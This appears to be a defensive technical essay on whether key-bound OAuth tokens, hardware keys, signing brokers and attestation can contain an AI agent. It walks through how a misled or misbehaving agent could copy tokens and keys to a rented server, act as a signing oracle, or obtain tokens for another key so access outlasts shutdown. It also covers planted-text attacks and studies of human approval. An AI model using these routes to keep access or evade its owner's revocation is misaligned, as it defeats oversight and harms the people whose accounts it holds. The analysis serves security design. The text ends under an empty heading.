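If the private key is in secure hardware, the agent process can't copy it to another machine. The agent can still sign with the key, including on another machine's behalf, and in many systems it can get a new token bound to a different key.

The engineers who designed these systems acknowledge this limit. Fett and colleagues write that nobody can rely on DPoP's security once an adversary can run code inside the client. DBSC ties website logins to a device, but W3C states in its draft that the system does not aim to stop an attacker from using a session while present on that device.

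Both documents are about intruders, such as a malicious script in a web page or malware on a laptop. An AI agent that can run code it has written already has the access these intruders must break in to get. The servers receive the same signatures whether the agent acts on its own initiative or follows instructions that someone planted.

The most detailed analysis is in *OAuth 2.0 for Browser-Based Applications* by Parecki, De Ryck and Waite, which the IETF published in August 2026 as RFC 10017. It examines what malicious JavaScript can do inside an application that holds OAuth tokens. The malicious code has the same privileges as the application's own code, so it can call the same functions and tamper with any defence that runs inside the application.

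### Copying the token, with or without its key

Suppose the travel agent sends its short-lived bearer token to a rented server. The server can keep its access after that token expires if the agent keeps sending new ones. Parecki and colleagues describe a script that sends out the newest token every ten seconds, so the receiving machine has a valid token for as long as the application runs.

Refresh tokens have a separate defence called rotation. The authorization server issues a new refresh token at each use and treats any reuse of an old one as a sign of theft. The script can defeat this by deleting the application's copy after stealing it. Only the thief then uses the token, so no old token is reused.

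Key binding stops both attacks if the private key stays where it is, DPoP servers require nonces, and services using mutual TLS don't resume connections.

If the key is an ordinary file, the agent can send it to a rented server along with the token. Nonces don't help, because the rented server can sign each new one. Even if the agent is switched off, that server keeps its access until the token expires or, if it also has a usable refresh token, until the authorization server stops renewing its access.

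A hardware key prevents this kind of copying, provided that the agent didn't create it with a setting that allows export.

### Using the key as a signing oracle

A signing oracle is a component that signs whatever it is given, so a program with access to it can produce the same signatures as if it held the key, for as long as the access lasts. A TPM that signs for any program allowed to call it is a signing oracle for the agent process. It cannot check whether the traveller would want the request behind a signature.

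*Features*, the Android Open Source Project's documentation page on key storage, says that hardware keys don't provide much security if an attacker can use them at will, though they are still safer than keys an attacker can extract.

How many keys an agent can use this way depends on how much of the machine it controls. According to Android Developers' *Android Keystore system*, someone who takes over one app may be able to use that app's keys, and someone who takes over the operating system may be able to use every app's. Neither can extract keys held in secure hardware. On computers, W3C expects that any program running under the user's account will probably be able to sign with DBSC's keys. An agent that runs commands under its owner's account might therefore be able to use the browser's keys as well as its own.

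DPoP, mutual TLS and secure hardware all allow an agent to use the key through a process it controls, because that is how the agent does its ordinary work. The agent can keep using the key for as long as the process runs and the authorization server renews its tokens. The owner can end this use by stopping the process, disabling the key or revoking the tokens.

The hardware can also require a user action that the agent process can't perform. Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues (2019), in *The Android Platform Security Model*, recognise that an attacker who controls Android's core could use the secure hardware as an oracle. For this reason, an app can require the user to unlock a key with a PIN or fingerprint, or to press a physical button that the hardware itself detects. Each unlock can cover a single use or a set period.

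This works for a person who approves a few payments a day, but not for an agent that signs every request. A flight search that takes 1,000 DPoP requests would need 1,000 button presses. If one approval instead unlocks the key for an hour, the agent can use the key to sign anything during that hour. With mutual TLS, the traveller could approve each new connection, but the approval would cover every request the agent then sent over that connection.

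A button press also doesn't show that the person knows what the key is signing. Mayrhofer and colleagues describe an Android feature for this, called Protected Confirmation. The secure part of the phone displays a message, and the user presses a button to confirm that they've seen it. The app can then prove to a server that the user confirmed that exact message. An airline could require such a confirmation for each booking, with the flight and price in the message, and let the agent search without one. A DPoP proof that the user approved with a button press would be much weaker evidence, because it doesn't cover the body of the request, which contains the flight and price.

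Android's key system can also limit how often a key signs, by requiring a minimum number of seconds between uses or capping the number of uses between restarts. A ten-second minimum would limit an agent to 360 signatures an hour. But according to the Android Open Source Project, ordinary apps can't set either limit.

### Serving requests for another machine

An agent process can let a rented server use its access in two ways. It can forward the server's requests to the airline and pass back the replies, or it can supply only the signatures and let the server contact the airline directly. Fett and colleagues note that an attacker can use new proofs on either the victim's device or their own for as long as the client is online.

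If the rented server sends whole requests through the agent process, it never holds a credential. The airline sees the agent's usual network address, token and key. Parecki and colleagues say that the server receiving such requests can't distinguish them from legitimate ones, and that it is commonly accepted that no security measure in the application can prevent them. The rented server loses access as soon as the agent process stops or the connection between them drops.

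An agent that signs for a rented server can give that server access that lasts for a while after the agent stops signing. With DPoP, the rented server holds the token and a few signed proofs, and the proofs stop working when the resource server's nonce expires. With mutual TLS, the agent signs the opening handshake, and the rented server then holds the encrypted connection. It can send requests over that connection without further signatures, even after the agent has gone, until the connection closes or the token expires.

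Another machine may therefore keep its access longer under mutual TLS than under DPoP with short-lived nonces. If the rented server also has a refresh token and an open connection to the authorization server, it might be able to renew its access. A service can limit this by closing connections after a few minutes and refusing to resume them.

### Getting a token for a different key

In key substitution, an attacker gets a new token bound to a key they chose, instead of copying the protected key. Parecki and colleagues call the theft of newly issued tokens the most dangerous attack on applications that handle OAuth entirely in the browser. A malicious script starts a new login in a hidden part of the page. The user is already logged in at the authorization server, so the server may return a temporary code without prompting them. The attacker then exchanges the code for tokens bound to the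 attacker's own key.

The new tokens are independent of the application's existing ones, so protecting the existing tokens doesn't prevent this attack. The authorization server can't tell this login from a real one. Parecki and colleagues conclude that an application running in the browser has no practical defence against this attack, and that DPoP is ineffective because the attacker uses it with another key.

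An agent that does its own setup might not need a second login, because it can choose any key when it first gets a token. Fett and colleagues describe a similar attack in which malicious code replaces a client's cryptographic functions. W3C's goals for DBSC also exclude protection against an attacker who controls the browser when it registers a session. Such an attacker can bind the session to a key outside the TPM, or to a TPM that the attacker owns.

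An agent may also be able to switch to a different key when it refreshes a token. A public client has to keep using the same DPoP key, but a client with its own credentials doesn't. An agent process with such credentials can request an access token bound to the rented server's key, as long as the rented server supplies a proof made with that key. The traveller doesn't have to approve this, because the original approval still applies.

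In *Separating DPoP Bindings for Access and Refresh Tokens*, Rosomakho and Weith (2025) proposed giving refresh tokens a separate key. They had in mind an agent that manages many long-lived tokens for its users. The refresh key would stay in a hardware security module, and the machines doing the agent's work would use other keys for their short-lived access tokens. Disabling the refresh key would immediately stop all renewals without involving the users.

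But as Rosomakho and Weith admit, someone who compromised the refresh key could get new access tokens bound to a key of their own. An agent process that could use the refresh key as a signing oracle could do the same. The proposal would make it easier to cut off renewals, but it would also let public clients change keys when refreshing. It was an individual draft and expired in April 2026.

### Which conclusions about web pages apply to agents

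The main conclusions of Parecki and colleagues are that code running inside a client can do whatever the client can do, that a server can't distinguish that code's requests from the client's own, and that a client that chooses its own key can choose a different one next time. These conclusions don't depend on JavaScript, so they apply equally to a program driven by an AI model.

The hidden login does depend on the browser, because it uses the traveller's existing session with the authorization server. An agent that runs as a separate program normally has no such session, so it has to ask the traveller, who can refuse, to log in or approve the request. An agent that operates the traveller's own browser may have the session, and could then use the hidden login much as the malicious script does.

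In other ways, an agent process is less restricted than a web page. Parecki and colleagues consider taking over a client less serious than stealing its tokens, partly because the browser still enforces some rules. It can, for example, stop a page from calling another site's API unless that site allows it, even if the API would accept the page's token. This rule doesn't restrict an agent process outside the browser. A page's code also usually stops when the user closes the page, whereas an agent may run for days.

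A web page can't keep a secret from its user, so applications that run entirely in the browser are public clients. An agent on a company's server, however, may have its own credentials. On the OAuth group's mailing list, De Ryck (2025) argued that malicious code in a page is far less severe than an attacker who controls the server side of a client with credentials. An agent process that holds its own credentials is closer to the more severe case.

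Parecki and colleagues strongly recommend moving the tokens of sensitive applications to a separate backend, which adds them to the page's requests. A malicious script can still send requests through the backend, but it can't take tokens or complete a new login, because it lacks the backend's credentials. For an agent, this design works only if the agent can't control the backend.

### The five attempts compared

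This table assumes that DPoP servers require short-lived nonces and that services using mutual TLS don't resume connections. "Hardware key" means a key that the agent can't export, used with either DPoP or mutual TLS.

| What the agent process does | DPoP | Mutual TLS | Hardware key | How long the access lasts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the token alone to another machine | Stops it | Stops it | Not needed | The other machine never gets access | Nothing to end |
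| Sends the token and a software key | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it | Stops it, because the agent can't copy the key | Until the token expires, or longer with a usable refresh token | Expiry or revocation |
| Uses a non-exportable key as a signing oracle | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it | As long as the process runs and its tokens are renewed | Stopping the process, disabling the key or revoking the tokens |
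| Serves requests for another machine | Doesn't stop it, but nonces limit leftover access | Doesn't stop it, and an open connection may outlast the process | Doesn't stop it | While the process runs, plus the life of a nonce or connection if it supplied signatures | Stopping the process, then expiry of whatever it left behind |
| Gets a new token bound to another key | Doesn't stop it unless the server restricts which keys it accepts | Doesn't stop it unless the server restricts which certificates it accepts | Doesn't stop it | As long as the new token and any refresh token issued with it | Expiry or revocation of the new tokens |

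### An agent that loses its host at noon

Suppose the travel agent's key is in a TPM and its access tokens last five minutes. The airline requires DPoP nonces and accepts each one for 60 seconds. The agent gets its last access token at 11:58, and its owner switches off the machine at noon. Until noon, the agent helps a rented server, which keeps running after the shutdown.

| What the agent did for the rented server before noon | When the rented server loses access |
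|---|---|
| Sent it a copy of the token only | It never had access |
| Forwarded its requests | 12:00 |
| Sent it the token and signed DPoP proofs for it | 12:01 at the latest |
| Got it one access token, issued at 11:58 and bound to the rented server's own key | 12:03 |
| Got it a new access token and refresh token, both bound to the rented server's own key | Hours or days later |

Once the machine is off, the rented server has nothing it can use if the agent only forwarded requests. Any proofs the agent signed for the server remain usable until the last nonce expires. The token is valid until 12:03, but the server can't sign a proof with a newer nonce.

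The case that ends at 12:03 applies to an agent that has its own credentials and can name a different key when it refreshes its token. If those credentials depend on a hardware key, and the authorization server rejects statements of the client's identity that the agent signed long in advance, the rented server can't refresh again by itself. If the credentials are a password in a file, the agent could send the password and the refresh token to the rented server, which could then keep renewing its access.

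In the last case, suppose the agent started a new login at 11:30 and the traveller approved it. The new refresh token lasts eight hours, as in an example from Parecki and colleagues. Every five minutes, the rented server uses it to get another access token, signing every proof and every nonce with its own key. The last renewal can happen just before 7:30 p.m., so access continues until almost 7:35. The rented server would need about 90 access tokens to cover the afternoon.

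Parecki and colleagues forbid servers from extending this eight-hour limit each time a browser application refreshes its token. For other clients, an authorization server might keep extending the limit as long as the client uses the token regularly, so the access would have no fixed end.

Destroying the TPM at noon wouldn't help, because the new tokens don't depend on it. The owner has to revoke them at the authorization server, and may not know they exist. Five-minute tokens and nonces work well against an agent that only relays requests, but offer almost no protection once it has a refresh token for another key.

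### Requiring a person to approve each new grant

An authorization server can require a person to approve a new login before it issues tokens. Parecki and colleagues agree that this would stop silent logins, but they don't consider it practical for web pages. Many web applications log in silently each time a page loads, and users who are asked repeatedly tend to approve without thinking.

The first objection is weaker for agents. An agent can use its refresh token for routine renewals, so it might need a new approval for each service only once every few weeks. But the traveller may still approve a bad request, especially if it arrives while the agent is busy with a real task. The approval page typically shows the application's name and the permissions it wants. OAuth doesn't require it to show which key the tokens will be bound to, and few people would recognise a thumbprint anyway. The victims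 of the EvilTokens phishing service, for example, approved the attackers' access on Microsoft's real login page.

The server also has to apply the rule every time. Parecki and colleagues allow it to skip asking the user if the user has approved the same application before and the reply goes to a web address that the application registered. An agent operating the traveller's browser could benefit from this exception. An agent that changes keys while refreshing a token doesn't start a new login, so no approval rule for new logins covers it.

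### Registering keys in advance

The authorization server can also list the keys it accepts for each client and refuse to bind tokens to any others. Mutual TLS already supports this for clients that register a self-signed certificate. DPoP has no standard equivalent. Its registration setting records that a client always uses DPoP but not which key it uses, so a server would have to add the rule itself.

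W3C's DBSC draft includes a version of this defence for companies that run several websites with a single login. Malware with brief access to a computer could imitate the login to a second site and register a key it had created. The draft therefore lets the second site require the key that the browser already uses at the first. The second site should accept only keys it has already received from the first.

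This works only if nobody had compromised the computer when the browser registered the original key. Likewise, if the travel agent creates and registers its own key, the list may contain a key that the agent can copy. The owner could register the key before starting the agent, or the server could ask for attestation that the key is in hardware.

The agent must also be unable to change the list. Some authorization servers let any program register as a new client, so an agent could register a new name with a new key. The traveller would then have to notice the unfamiliar name on the approval page. Fixed keys also make routine key changes harder, since someone other than the agent has to add each replacement.

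With key registration, an agent gains nothing by substituting another key, provided that the list of registered keys and the original key are both sound. The agent can still act as a signing oracle, using the registered key to sign requests for other machines.

### Naming the key at the start of a login

DPoP includes an optional parameter called "dpop_jkt", which lets a client name its key at the start of a login. It works as follows.

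1. The client puts the thumbprint of its public key in the request that opens the login page.
2. The authorization server stores the thumbprint with the temporary code it issues.
3. When a client redeems the code, the server compares the thumbprint with the key in that client's DPoP proof and refuses the request if they differ.

This protects the code on its way back to the client. Fett and colleagues give the example of a thief who finds a code in a log. A code is supposed to work only once, but a server that runs on several machines may briefly accept it twice. Without the parameter, a thief who also had any other secret the server required could redeem the code with another key and get a token bound to that key.

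The parameter doesn't help if the attacker started the login, because whoever starts it chooses the thumbprint. Jonas Primbs made this point in the mailing list discussion that De Ryck took part in. He was describing an attack in which the attacker generates the key before the user logs in, so the code is correctly bound to the attacker's key. An agent that starts its own login can likewise choose the thumbprint of the rented server's key.

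Fett and colleagues also describe a stronger version, in which the client first sends its login request directly to the authorization server with a DPoP proof. The proof shows that someone involved in the request controls the private key, but not who. The rented server could still supply the proof.

The parameter becomes more useful if the server also has a list of registered keys. The server can then check the thumbprint before showing the approval page and reject an unknown key without relying on the traveller to notice it.

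### How much it helps to keep misuse local

W3C argues that malware is easier to detect and stop if it has to act on the victim's device. A thief can collect bearer cookies from thousands of computers and use them later from somewhere else, but to use bound sessions, the thief has to keep each computer infected and online. The W3C draft gives no measurements of how much easier detection becomes.

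Keeping misuse local helps the agent's owner, who may be able to record what the agent process does, limit which machines it can contact and switch off its host. In the noon example, the owner can use these controls to end the rented server's access within about a minute if the agent has only forwarded requests or signed proofs. If the server has a copy of a software key, the owner has to revoke the tokens or wait for them to expire.

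The argument against relying on the binding is that the agent already has the authority it might misuse. If planted text tricks it into making a booking, the request still carries a valid signature. The agent can also do damage quickly. Even with a TPM that takes 0.2 seconds per signature, it can make 300 requests a minute, and mutual TLS allows far more over a single connection.

Local misuse can also be harder for the service to detect. If the agent forwards an attacker's requests, they come from the agent's normal address and mix with its ordinary traffic, whereas Okta saw unusual locations in most account takeovers. Binding therefore shifts some of the detection work from the airline to the agent's owner, and it helps less if the owner isn't monitoring the agent.

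Which view is more convincing depends on the threat. Where the key is stored matters a great deal against an outside thief or an agent that tries to keep its access after a shutdown, as long as the agent can't get tokens for another key. Binding does little to stop a misled agent from doing harm during its normal work, and narrower permissions or approval of individual actions would help more.

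## Can signing be moved out of the agent's reach?

An owner can give the key to a separate program, called a signer or broker. The agent process then asks the signer for an action, such as booking a particular flight, instead of giving it a hash to sign. The signer checks the request against the owner's rules and builds the proof itself. The agent can still misuse anything the rules permit, so the protection depends on how strict the rules are and whether the agent can bypass the signer.

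### What a separate signer does

Suppose the travel agent and its signer run under different accounts on one computer. A booking could work as follows.

1. The agent process sends the signer a plain request with the airline's address and the booking details, but no token or signature.
2. The signer checks its rules, which might limit the addresses, the functions and the number of bookings per day.
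3. The signer opens its own connection to the airline, adds the access token and a fresh DPoP proof, and sends the request.
4. The signer passes the airline's reply back to the agent, without any credentials.

The agent process never holds a token, a proof or an open connection to the airline, so it has nothing to send to a rented server. If only the signer can log in and refresh tokens, the agent can't switch to another key either. The agent can still relay the rented server's requests, but only those the rules allow.

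If the signer handed the finished proof to the agent instead of sending the request itself, the agent could attach a different booking, because DPoP doesn't cover the request body. With mutual TLS, the agent would get a whole connection, and the signer couldn't inspect the requests sent over it.

Companies already use brokers like this for ordinary API keys. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a system for healthcare in which a second container beside each agent holds the keys. The agent sends its requests to a local address, and the second container adds the key, forwards the requests and limits their destination, size and frequency. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a firewall by the cloud company Vercel that adds credentials as requests leave the agent's sandbox, the closed environment where its code runs. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*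 (2026) tested one vendor's vault and found that an agent could complete a call without holding a reusable credential, and that the vault sent no credentials to unrelated addresses.

Keeping credentials away from agents is therefore practical today. But a broker full of API keys is as attractive to attackers as Drift's store of tokens, so key-bound tokens and a hardware key are still worth using at the broker.

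### Why the signer needs rules

In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, Sambrook and Sovio (2026) tested whether planted text could make an agent sign the wrong document when the agent could call a protected key without further checks. They mostly used a software imitation of a hardware keystore. Of 108 attempts, 18 produced a signature, but none did when their checks were switched on.

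In the most effective check, the owner registers a hash of the document to be signed before the agent reads anything from outside, and the signer refuses any other document. An AI model that judged whether a request matched the user's intent was much less reliable. It blocked all 60 attempts to substitute a file with an unrelated name, but none of the 60 in which the substitute had a plausible name, such as "contract_v2_final_approved.txt" in place of "contract.txt".

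If the owner hasn't registered a document, the system asks a person. In the attack tests nobody answered, and the system treated silence as refusal, so the perfect result in those cases doesn't show how well real people would decide.

A traveller usually can't register an exact booking before the agent has searched for flights, but could set the passenger, route and maximum price. Sambrook and Sovio similarly suggest that the owner of a payment set the amount and recipient before the agent reads the invoice.

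With a TPM, a signature took about 0.35 seconds without the AI judge and 1.4 seconds with it. The judge handled fewer than one request per second, and Sambrook and Sovio rule out using their system to sign every API request. A signer for DPoP would have to rely mainly on fixed rules, which can be short. The broker in *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) has about 160 lines of code and blocked all four kinds of attack it was tested against, including token theft.

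The agent must also have no other way to use the key. Sambrook and Sovio warn that if ordinary tools on the same machine can use the key, an agent that runs commands could get a signature by saving a code change with Git, without going through any of the checks.

### The Agent Authenticator

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a signer modelled on passkeys, the key pairs that people use to log in to websites without a password. Each passkey works for one website, and the browser supplies the website's address, so a fake site can't obtain a login for the real one. A person must make a gesture each time a passkey is used, so agents can't simply use passkeys themselves.

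In Ganesan's design, the authenticator is a daemon (a background program) that runs outside the agent's account or sandbox. It keeps its keys in secure hardware, with a separate key for each agent and service. Another program, the runtime, launches the agent and makes its network connections. The runtime takes the destination of each request from the live TLS connection, even if the model's output names a different one.

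A person sets the limits by signing a mandate, which specifies the agent's key, the services and actions the key may be used for, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. The person signs a hash of the mandate with an ordinary passkey, so existing passkey devices would work. The service checks evidence of how well the agent's key is protected, then stores the mandate with the public key.

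Suppose the traveller's mandate lets the agent search flights and create bookings at one airline, but requires fresh approval for each booking. An allowed booking works as follows.

1. The agent finds a flight for $240 and asks to book it.
2. The runtime connects to the airline, which sends a challenge. The authenticator receives the challenge and the address of the live connection.
3. The authenticator finds its key for that address and checks that the mandate allows bookings.
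4. The authenticator sends a summary of the booking to the traveller's phone, and the traveller approves it with a passkey. The approval covers this one action, so nobody can reuse it for another.
5. The authenticator signs a statement containing the address, the challenge and the action, and attaches the approval.
6. The airline checks the signatures, the mandate and the approval. It then issues a short-lived access token bound to the agent's key with DPoP.

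A flight search skips step 4, because the mandate alone is enough.

Suppose a hotel page contains planted text telling the agent to confirm its account at "airline-refunds.example", and the agent obeys. The model may describe the site as the airline's, but the live connection is to airline-refunds.example. The authenticator has no key for that address, so it refuses to sign and records the refusal. If the text instead tells the agent to change the payment card at the real airline, the authenticator finds a key but refuses because the mandate doesn't list that action.

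If planted text led the agent to pick a bad flight, the booking would pass both checks, and only the traveller could stop it by refusing approval. The airline also has to compare the booking it receives with the one the traveller approved.

The Agent Authenticator was designed by a single independent researcher, Ganesan, who hasn't built a full version and reports no measurements of its speed, usability or deployment. The security analysis is informal, as is the argument that the design would have blocked or contained five known incidents. Services would also have to accept the new signed statements. For services that don't, the authenticator could fetch an ordinary token through a broker and keep it hidden from the model.

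### Do people check what they approve?

The closest test of this combination of standing limits and fresh approvals had discouraging results. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who don't work in software supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the agent's task.

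| | Asked about every action | Set standing rules first |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10.9 |
| Excess actions approved when asked | 40% | 67% |
| Excess actions blocked overall | 60% | 40% |

People in the second group could set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off most decisions, and then approved most of the requests.

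The experiment involved no real money or accounts, and some of the excess actions were fairly harmless, such as phoning the airport. The approval rates aren't fully comparable, because the second group was asked only where its own rules required it. Still, the group with fewer prompts approved more, so showing people fewer prompts may not be enough to make them careful.

Human review seems to get worse in long sessions. The website Hyrax reports a test by Anthropic in which people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while an automatic classifier blocked 89% throughout. Anthropic used its data to argue for making automatic review the default in its coding agent, so it had an interest in the comparison. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts,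 although most of those prompts are probably for safe commands.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its approval requests carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

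Some prompts give people little information to judge by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example showing a command that runs a script but not what the script would do.

A better display may help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested prompts that state an action's consequence, including what it would complete when combined with earlier steps. People made fewer unsafe approvals with these prompts than with a detailed log, but the sample was too small to be sure of the difference.

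For the travel agent, this favours asking the user rarely, and showing the flight, passenger and price when it does ask. It also favours hard limits set in advance, such as a maximum price. Ganesan likewise limits approvals to listed actions, but acknowledges that only user studies can show whether people would read the approval requests.

### How the signer identifies the caller

A signer also has to distinguish its own agent's requests from those of other programs on the machine. On a developer's computer, the Agent Authenticator signs only for processes it launched. It identifies them by their lineage (which program started which) and, where the operating system supports it, by their code signatures.

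A lineage check can exclude malware that reached the computer separately from the agent. But if the agent installs a malicious package, it starts the package's installation script, so the script would presumably pass the check. Ganesan notes that most desktop operating systems can't attest which process asked for a signature, which makes lineage a software check that an administrator can defeat.

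The runtime, the program that manages the agent, has a similar weakness. Many coding agents run the model's commands under the same account as the runtime, so a command might tamper with the runtime and make it report a false address to the authenticator. To rely on the address, the owner has to keep the runtime out of the agent's reach as well.

Stronger separation gives the signer a more reliable but coarser answer about who is calling.

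| Where the signer runs | What it can establish about the caller | What an agent with administrator rights can do |
|---|---|---|
| Same account as the agent | Which process is calling, though another program may have tampered with it | Take over the signer, often without needing those rights |
| Another account on the same machine | Which account the caller uses | Take over the signer and use its keys |
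| Another container on the same machine | Which container or group of containers the caller is in | Take over the signer if its rights cover the whole machine |
| Outside the agent's virtual machine | Which virtual machine the caller is in | Control its own virtual machine, but still only send requests to the signer |

Containers share the machine's operating system, so a flaw in that system can let an agent escape its container. A virtual machine has its own operating system, and an agent with administrator rights inside it normally can't read the memory of a signer outside, unless the agent also has permission to manage the host.

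An owner can avoid the lineage problem by giving each agent its own virtual machine and its own key. The signer then treats everything inside the machine, including malicious packages, as the agent and gives it only the agent's permissions. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a related split in a commercial service, which runs the program that calls the model separately from the sandbox that executes code and keeps credentials out of the sandbox.

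Ganesan's threat model excludes attackers with administrator rights on the developer's machine. An agent with those rights could make the authenticator sign anything, though it still couldn't copy a hardware key. Some limits would remain, because the airline also checks the mandate and the agent can't forge the traveller's passkey signature. But the agent might trick the traveller into signing. An ordinary passkey prompt doesn't show the data being signed, so a hijacked authenticator could send the phone a summary of one booking and the hash of another.

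### Rules enforced by the processor

A processor can enforce some rules even if an attacker controls the operating system. *KeyVisor* (Schwarz, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) describes an experimental processor extension that does this.

1. A program gives the processor a key and a set of rules.
2. The processor encrypts the key with an internal key that no software can read, and ties the rules to the result. It returns this package, called a handle, and the program erases the original key.
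3. When a program uses the handle, the processor checks the rules, decrypts the key internally and performs the operation.

The rules can limit which operations the key performs, which process may use it and how many times. Authorised software can also revoke a handle. Schwarz and colleagues point out that TPMs can't apply rules based on which process is calling.

Restricting a key to one process works only while the kernel, the core of the operating system, is uncompromised. The processor recognises a process by a register that points to the process's memory map. The kernel sets that register, so a compromised kernel can run malicious code under the permitted process's identity. The other rules still hold because they don't depend on the kernel.

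A limit on uses could therefore restrain even an agent that had taken over its operating system. If the owner allowed 50 uses, the agent would get at most 50, although it could choose what each one was for.

KeyVisor can't yet sign for DPoP or mutual TLS. Its prototype supports only AES-GCM, an encryption method in which both sides share one secret key, whereas key-bound tokens need public-key signatures. Schwarz and colleagues say the design could in principle cover the keys used for those signatures. The rule checks take little processor time, since unwrapping and verifying a handle added only 93 cycles to each operation.

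### Keys that work only under stated conditions

WinMagic, a security software company, proposes making a hardware key usable only while certain conditions hold, such as the user being present or the computer running approved software. If a condition fails, the computer stops signing, and nobody has to send a revocation message.

The company has submitted two individual drafts to the IETF. *Condition-Bounded Credentials for Workload and Agent Identity* (Nguyen-Huu, Nikitin and O'Leary, July 2026) sets out the general idea. *Condition-Bound Keys for Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and DPoP*, written by the same employees in August, applies it to OAuth tokens. Both are one vendor's proposals, and the August draft has no threat model or worked method of attestation.

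Software on the computer checks the conditions by reading sensors, such as one that detects whether the user is nearby, and by checking the state of the system. The hardware stops the key from leaving, but Nguyen-Huu and colleagues describe the decision to allow its use as "a software judgment". An agent with administrator rights might therefore be able to fake a condition and keep the key working.

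Existing connections and proofs can outlast a condition, just as they can outlast the agent process. If the traveller walks away at 12:10, a mutual-TLS connection opened at noon keeps working. The current versions of HTTP don't let a server request the client's certificate again on an open connection, so the service has to close the connection.

Even accurate conditions are little evidence that the user wants a request. The August draft forbids treating a person's presence as approval of anything. A traveller can be sitting at the laptop while planted text misleads the agent, and every condition will still hold.

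Nobody is present when an agent works overnight, so it needs permission granted in advance. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues say this permission should be short-lived and narrow. If the agent runs on a cloud server, the conditions apply to that server, not to the traveller's laptop.

A key that depends only on the computer's state also can't be used to tell the agent apart from other programs on that computer. The drafts address this by giving each actor its own key, but something on the computer still has to identify which program is trying to use a key.

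The airline sees only a signature, which looks the same whether or not any conditions applied to the key. To rely on such conditions, a server needs evidence of them, which it normally collects when the owner registers the key.

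## What does attestation add?

A valid signature doesn't show where the private key is or which software requested the signature. Attestation provides some of this information as evidence signed by the hardware. The airline can then refuse to bind tokens to keys stored in software, which an agent could otherwise register and copy. But even good evidence about a machine reveals little about what an AI model running on it will do.

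### Who produces the evidence and who checks it

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, IETF RFC 9334, 2023) gives the usual names for the parties.

- The attester produces evidence about itself. Here it is the computer that runs the travel agent.
- The verifier checks the evidence against a list of acceptable values and signs a result.
- The relying party uses the result to decide what to allow. Here it is the airline's authorization server.
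- An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the hardware, for example by certifying a key that exists only inside the chip.

The airline could verify the evidence itself, but TPMs, phones and cloud servers produce evidence in different formats. A separate verifier can turn all of them into one kind of result, and the airline then has to trust only the verifier's signature.

The result can reach the airline in two ways. In the passport model, the agent's computer gets a signed result from the verifier and shows it to the airline. In the background-check model, the computer sends its evidence to the airline, which forwards it to the verifier and receives the result.

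### Evidence about the key, the program and the machine

Key attestation shows that a key is in secure hardware and that software can't export it. A TPM can sign a statement containing a key's public half and its settings, including whether the TPM may release the private half.

Client attestation shows that the program asking for a token is a genuine copy of a known program. The program's developer often vouches for this after collecting evidence from the phone or computer.

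Platform attestation shows which software a machine started. Birkholz and colleagues describe the usual method. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader before starting it, the bootloader hashes the kernel, and the kernel can hash an application. A TPM combines these hashes, known as measurements, in a register that software can add to but can't set to a value of its choice:

```
new register value = hash(old register value, new measurement)
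```

If any component or the order of the components changes, the final value changes too. The TPM records the measurements it receives without inspecting the software itself, so a compromised early component can give false measurements for everything that starts after it.

| Evidence | Misuse it can stop | Misuse it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Key attestation | Registering a software key, or a hardware key that software can export | Using the key in place, signing for another machine, or registering a key in another machine's TPM |
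| Client attestation | Another program posing as the client to get its own token | Requests from a genuine client that planted text has misled |
| Platform attestation | Registering a key from a machine that started altered software, such as one without the owner's signer | Tampering after the machine has started, or a second machine that starts the same software |

Key attestation alone doesn't prevent key substitution. If the rented server has a genuine TPM, it can create a non-exportable key in the TPM and obtain valid attestation evidence for that key.

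The airline therefore also needs to know whose TPM it is. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to admit only the laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. The company can list its devices with the verifier or run its own endorser, which vouches only for them. The travel agent's owner could likewise register a specific TPM with the airline.

### Registering a key with evidence

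Suppose the airline's authorization server accepts only hardware keys and uses the background-check model. The travel agent could then get its token as follows.

1. The authorization server sends the agent a nonce.
2. The agent asks the TPM to create a signing key that software can't export.
3. The TPM has a separate attestation key, which its manufacturer has vouched for. With this key, the TPM signs the nonce together with the new public key and its settings. It also signs the nonce with the boot measurements.
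4. The agent sends this evidence to the authorization server, along with a DPoP proof made with the new key.
5. The authorization server forwards the evidence to the verifier, which checks the manufacturer's certificate, the signatures, the nonce, the key's settings and the measurements.
6. The verifier returns a signed result that includes the new key's thumbprint.
7. The authorization server compares this thumbprint with that of the key in the DPoP proof. If they match, it puts the thumbprint in the access token's "cnf" claim.

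The nonce shows that the evidence is new. Without it, the agent could send evidence from last month, before someone altered the machine's software.

The evidence identifies the new key, so if the agent swaps in another, the two thumbprints differ and step 7 exposes the swap. If the evidence contained only the nonce and the boot measurements, the agent could send it with a DPoP proof made with a software key. The TPM would be genuine, the nonce fresh and the measurements correct, so the server would bind the token to the software key, which the agent could then copy to the rented server.

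Birkholz and colleagues state the general rule that evidence needs a secure link to the environment it describes. Without that link, a verifier might accept claims about a different, more trustworthy environment.

### The OAuth draft for attested clients

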